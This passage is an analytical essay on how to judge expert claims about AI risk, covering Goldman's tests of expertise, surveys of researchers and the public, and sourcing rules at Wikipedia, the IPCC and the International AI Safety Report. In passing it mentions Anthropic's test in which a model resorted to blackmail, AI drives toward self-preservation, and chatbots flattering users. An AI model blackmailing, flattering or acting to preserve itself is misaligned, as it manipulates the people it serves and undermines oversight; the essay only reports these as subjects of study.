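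Viewers of *The AI Doc* can't use even this test, because the people in it mostly talk to the director instead of to each other. The published exchange between titotal and Eli Lifland about the *AI 2027* model was more useful, because readers could see how Lifland answered the criticism.

Counting experts looks easier, but Goldman showed that agreement is worth little if the experts copy each other. His argument uses Bayes' rule. When experts X and Y both believe a claim, a listener should multiply the odds that it is true by:

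(chance X believes it if true ÷ chance X believes it if false) × (chance Y agrees with X if it is true ÷ chance Y agrees with X if it is false)

If an expert accepts true warnings 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, her acceptance doubles the odds that a warning is true. A listener who started at even odds should then move to 2 to 1. If five such experts accept the warning independently, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1. But if four of them repeat whatever the first one says, they are as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, so their agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

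Many people who fear extinction from AI learned the argument from the same few writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and many who dismiss the risk repeat a few famous sceptics. Agreement within either group is still some evidence that the group is right if its members would have noticed a bad argument. Yoshua Bengio, for example, had known the case for worrying about AI for years before he began warning people in 2023, so he is probably not just following someone else.

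Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about copied opinions is not always true. For instance, followers choose whom to follow, and if they usually choose well, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable. Levy raised a different difficulty, that outsiders can't easily tell sensible reliance from groupthink. Scientists depend on each other all the time, as a biologist does when she relies on evolutionary theory without being an expert in it.

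Counting the experts on each side wouldn't settle the debate over AI risk, even if every expert were independent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Goldman thought the number of experts on each side might decide a question when nearly all of them agree. When they are more evenly split, a smaller group can deserve more trust if its members are more reliable and more independent.

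### Interests and past record

Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid for the research is useful in a case like this, because the companies have an obvious interest in favourable conclusions.

The interests of people who talk about AI are harder to judge. A chief executive who warns of extinction may attract investors by making the company's product sound powerful, but may also provoke laws that restrict it. A safety researcher's next grant may depend on the danger seeming real, and an author who has built a career on exposing hype has a reason to find it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. Leaving removed one motive for slanting what he says, but he could still be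 wrong.

Goldman worried more about biases that a whole research community shares. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their findings to outsiders, and asking a second member of the same community won't reveal the exaggeration. Engineers who build AI and researchers who study its dangers could both have this problem.

Alvin Goldman thought a person's track record might be the best evidence of expertise, because claims that only experts can assess today may later become easy to check. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some real method, even if nobody else understands it.

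Predictions about AI revenue or test scores can eventually be checked against results, and *AI 2027* has already graded its own. A good record on revenue is only weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, a claim that can never be checked this way.

Luck also produces impressive records. If 1,000 people each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right. Goldman therefore gave more credit for questions with many possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the Moon. A forecast that a company will earn $18 billion is a better test than a forecast that AI will become more important.

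Levy agrees that people use these five kinds of evidence. He thinks the evidence can help people who trust one good source to extend that trust to others, but he doubts that it does much for people who start out trusting the wrong sources. Someone who already trusts AI companies will notice the campaigners' grants, and someone who trusts the campaigners will notice the companies' share prices. Levy may be too pessimistic about simple facts, since a reader didn't need to trust Andy Masley to repeat his division and find that the water figure was impossible.

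### What credentials in AI show

A degree or professorship shows that other specialists think someone has mastered a field's methods. It is weaker evidence of expertise in a neighbouring field, and no university offers a qualification in forecasting human extinction. Goldman also recognized a weaker kind of expert, who thoroughly knows the evidence and opinions in a dispute but may be wrong about the answer. Even Yudkowsky's critics could accept him as an expert in that sense.

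For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed people with credentials in AI to find out how much they know about research on its dangers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. He asked how well they knew four terms used in AI safety.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
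|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

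Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, not counting an unknown number who had "only heard" the name.

Even the correct figure doesn't prove that most of these people had never considered the idea, since 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. About 40% were also unfamiliar with each of the two harder machine-learning terms on Field's list, but few people would conclude that those respondents don't understand machine learning.

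People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments, not because they have rejected them. That may be true of some, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, so their worry may have led them to learn the terms. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was also weak (r = −0.23), so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

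The low response rate makes it risky to treat the percentages as the opinion of the profession. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only half of the people who didn't respond would agree, the figure for everyone he contacted would be about 53%. Agreeing with the statement also implies little about how serious someone thinks the risks are. In the same survey, 43% said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

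Some of the groups in Field's survey were very small. The safety researchers' average answers to all nine statements about AI are whole numbers divided by seven, so the group seems to have had only seven members. Most of them had been through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They were much less likely than the academics to call the risks overstated, but such a small group, mostly from one programme, can't represent safety researchers in general.

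### What happened when experts read the arguments

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk would change experts' minds. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarizing the fear that AI will pursue the wrong aims
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, an older warning that concentrates on other technologies
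- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the baseline

Participants rated their agreement with the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. One participant complained that the reasoning in a text, evidently Aschenbrenner's, resembled that in Ray Kurzweil's books, which extrapolate from transistor counts to human-level intelligence. Another dismissed the reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

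Only 87 people in Field's experiment got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups this size gives a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise, but the margin would probably still be about 0.4. The essays in Scott Alexander's experiment raised concern by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, or about 0.2 on a five-point one. Field's experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

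Field saw the small changes as support for his view that experts hold stable worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people can control or an agent they can't. He may well be right, but failing to find an effect with 22 people per group is weak evidence that there is none. The experiment also can't establish that Russell is the best person to persuade engineers. The results are some evidence against the idea that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity, since in that case reading the arguments should have reduced scepticism. But this evidence is limited, because a text that takes under five minutes to read can't make anyone familiar with a field.

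### How far experts and the public differ

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the opinions of 119 academic AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the German public. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or seeing humans as a threat, and each participant rated 15 chosen at random. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

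| What people rated | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts, but the gaps were modest. The gap in perceived risk was about 0.4 of a step on the six-point response scale, where each step equals 40 points in the table. Even the experts' overall verdict was slightly negative.

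The experts in Brauner and colleagues' study rated the scenarios as more likely, on average, than the public did. But the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity and that people will lose control of it. The experts gave a higher rating to the statement that AI will favour certain groups of people. This is consistent with the view that killer-robot stories distract the public from discrimination, but the study didn't ask what people had watched or read, so it can't show whether such stories caused the difference.

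Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and by emailing people who had recently published. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognized authorities, and the other 62 said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

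A larger American survey, published by the Pew Research Center in 2025, found a much wider gap on a broader question. Fifty-six percent of the AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

None of this shows that the public is mistaken. The experts chose to work on AI, so they may have the kind of bias that worried Goldman. In the German study, experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks when judging AI's overall value, while the public gave them about twice as much. Technical knowledge of AI isn't enough to determine which weighting is right.

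### Written rules for admitting sources

Some institutions have written rules on which sources their contributors may use. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, self-published material such as blogs, newsletters and forum posts is "largely not acceptable". The policy makes an exception for an "established subject-matter expert" whose work in the relevant field has already appeared in reliable, independent publications. Editors may never use a self-published source for claims about a living person other than its author, even if the author is an expert.

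The exception leaves room for argument about which field is relevant. Hinton has published on neural networks for decades, so his blog post on how they learn would qualify. His post on whether governments will control AI in time is a less clear case. According to Wikipedia's *When can you cite a preprint invoking expert SPS?*, editors often use the exception to justify citing blog posts and preprints (papers posted before peer review). Much of the research on AI first appears as preprints.

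Wikipedia editors also disagree about what "self-published" means when an organization releases its own work (*Verifiability/SPS RfC*). A note to the verifiability policy counts company websites as self-published, which would include Anthropic's report of its blackmail test. Editors can still cite such a report for what the company says about itself, as long as the claim isn't exceptional or "unduly self-serving".

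For exceptional claims, the policy requires several high-quality sources. An editor therefore couldn't state as fact that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but could report that Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in their book.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports the judge used as his standard in the *Dimmock* case, said in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued. It had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with one scientist. The panel admitted the mistake in 2010 and later tightened its procedure for using sources.

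The panel's authors must now prioritize peer-reviewed research. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but must check their quality and make unpublished ones available to reviewers. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and broadcasts are not acceptable at all.

The table shows how the two sets of rules would probably treat some of the works on AI risk.

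| Work | Wikipedia | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi's journal article on distraction | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's report of the blackmail test | Mainly for what Anthropic says about itself | Yes, after checking |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Yes, for what they argue | Perhaps, after checking |
| Titotal's critique of *AI 2027* | Probably not | No |
| *The AI Doc* | For what the speakers said | No |

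Rules based on where a work appeared can favour the less accurate source. Wikipedia accepts books from respected publishers, so its rules would have allowed Hao's wrong water figure, while Masley's newsletter correcting it would not have qualified on its own. Titotal's critique is probably the most careful examination of the *AI 2027* timeline, but its author is anonymous and can't point to a record of published work in the field.

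### How the AI safety report chooses evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Over 100 experts contributed. The countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit asked for the series, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. According to IISD, a policy institute, the advisory panel shapes the report's scope and reviews its drafts. But Bengio and colleagues say the experts had "full discretion over the report's content". Governments have more power over the IPCC's reports, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

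The list of contributors gives readers some assurance of independence in Goldman's sense. It includes Hinton and Russell, who warn of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Because their views differ so much, at least one of them would probably have objected to a statement if the evidence for it were poor. But they may agree only on cautious wording.

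The 2024 interim edition said that some of its sources had not passed peer review because the field moves too quickly. It promised to cite only high-quality work and listed signs of quality such as clear methods, an honest account of limitations and a fair discussion of objections. Unlike the climate panel's procedure, these tests don't depend on where a work appeared, so they could admit a careful forum post and exclude a careless journal article. But readers have to trust the authors to apply them fairly.

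In a briefing with the same title as the report, Fattahi (2026) says the 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Searching those references for forum posts or scenarios is only the first step in judging how much the report relies on them. The report could cite *AI 2027* as an example of a published forecast without endorsing any of its dates, or as support for a claim about when AI will automate research. The second use would need much better evidence, even though the reference would look the same.

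### Press offices, reviewers and screenings

Many institutions judge popular works without any written rule. Science media centres, the first of which was Britain's, collect comments from specialists and send them to journalists, often within hours of a news story. In May 2023 the British centre did this for the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which many leading AI scientists had signed.

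A reporter who gets a few such comments may still hear only one side. If 40% of AI researchers are seriously worried and a reporter reaches three at random, the chance that all three are on the same side is 28%. A Reuters Institute (2026) paper says that science journalism needs a new approach to trust because relying on consensus sometimes fails. AI risk is one such case because experts have not reached a consensus on it.

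Scientific journals also review popular books. In 2019 *Nature* asked David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, to review Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping advanced AI under human control, and his review was sceptical. Such reviews come out after the book does, so the reviewer can't require changes. But reviewers usually sign them, which is an advantage over peer review because readers can look up a reviewer's earlier writing and employer.

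Universities sometimes host works they haven't approved, so a campus screening isn't evidence that the university endorses the film. In May 2026 Dartmouth College showed *The AI Doc* and followed it with a panel of its own professors. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*, the panellists agreed that the film included diverse voices but thought it amplified hype and anxiety that benefit AI companies. Panellist Susan Brison wanted the film to cover more about growing wealth inequality.

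The panel deserves the same scrutiny as the film. Its members came from mathematics and computer science, film studies, cognitive science and related subjects, and the college's article doesn't describe any of them as a specialist in AI safety. Thalia Wheatley, a neuroscientist, said that AI is "100% affirming". Chatbots often flatter people, but they also correct them and refuse requests. A fact-checker would have questioned the figure, but nobody checks panel remarks before the audience hears them.

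Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, got a longer hearing at Harvard's event for the book. Kestin and Soares report that 93% of the people they surveyed thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority before the event, and 96% did after it. Harvard's name may impress people who hear about the event later, but lending a speaker a room is a much weaker endorsement than awarding him a degree.

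### Early warnings and hype

Strict rules about sources can keep out a warning until it is too late to act on. A reader who waited for peer review would have learned much later about METR's time horizons and Anthropic's blackmail test. Looser rules let in such findings earlier, but they also let in exaggerated announcements and essays like Matt Shumer's.

No rule for deciding which warnings to trust can admit every real danger and exclude every false alarm. Suppose 100 people issue warnings and 5 are right. A strict rule might admit 1 of those 5 and 2 of the 95 false alarms, so a third of the warnings readers see would be right. A looser rule that admitted 4 of the 5 and 40 of the false alarms would identify four times as many real dangers, but only one in eleven of the warnings it admitted would be right.

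The better rule depends on what readers will do with the warnings. Wikipedia can be strict because it summarizes what others have already established, and an important warning will usually reach newspapers first. An institute that tests AI systems can use a looser rule, since investigating a false alarm takes a few days. Price argues that a larger possible loss deserves attention at a lower probability, which supports a loose rule for what to investigate but not for what to state as fact.

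Governments have a harder choice because they may have to act before anyone is sure. In the law firm Wiggin's summary of what the safety report calls the "evidence dilemma," policymakers can act early on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for better evidence and act too late.

Including weaker sources but marking them can reduce the dilemma. The safety report's first full edition, published in January 2025, marked with an asterisk any reference that was published by an AI company or was a preprint whose authors mostly worked for one. Readers could then see Anthropic's findings and allow for its interests. But the mark only helps people who read the report itself, because a newspaper that repeats one of those findings is unlikely to print the asterisk.
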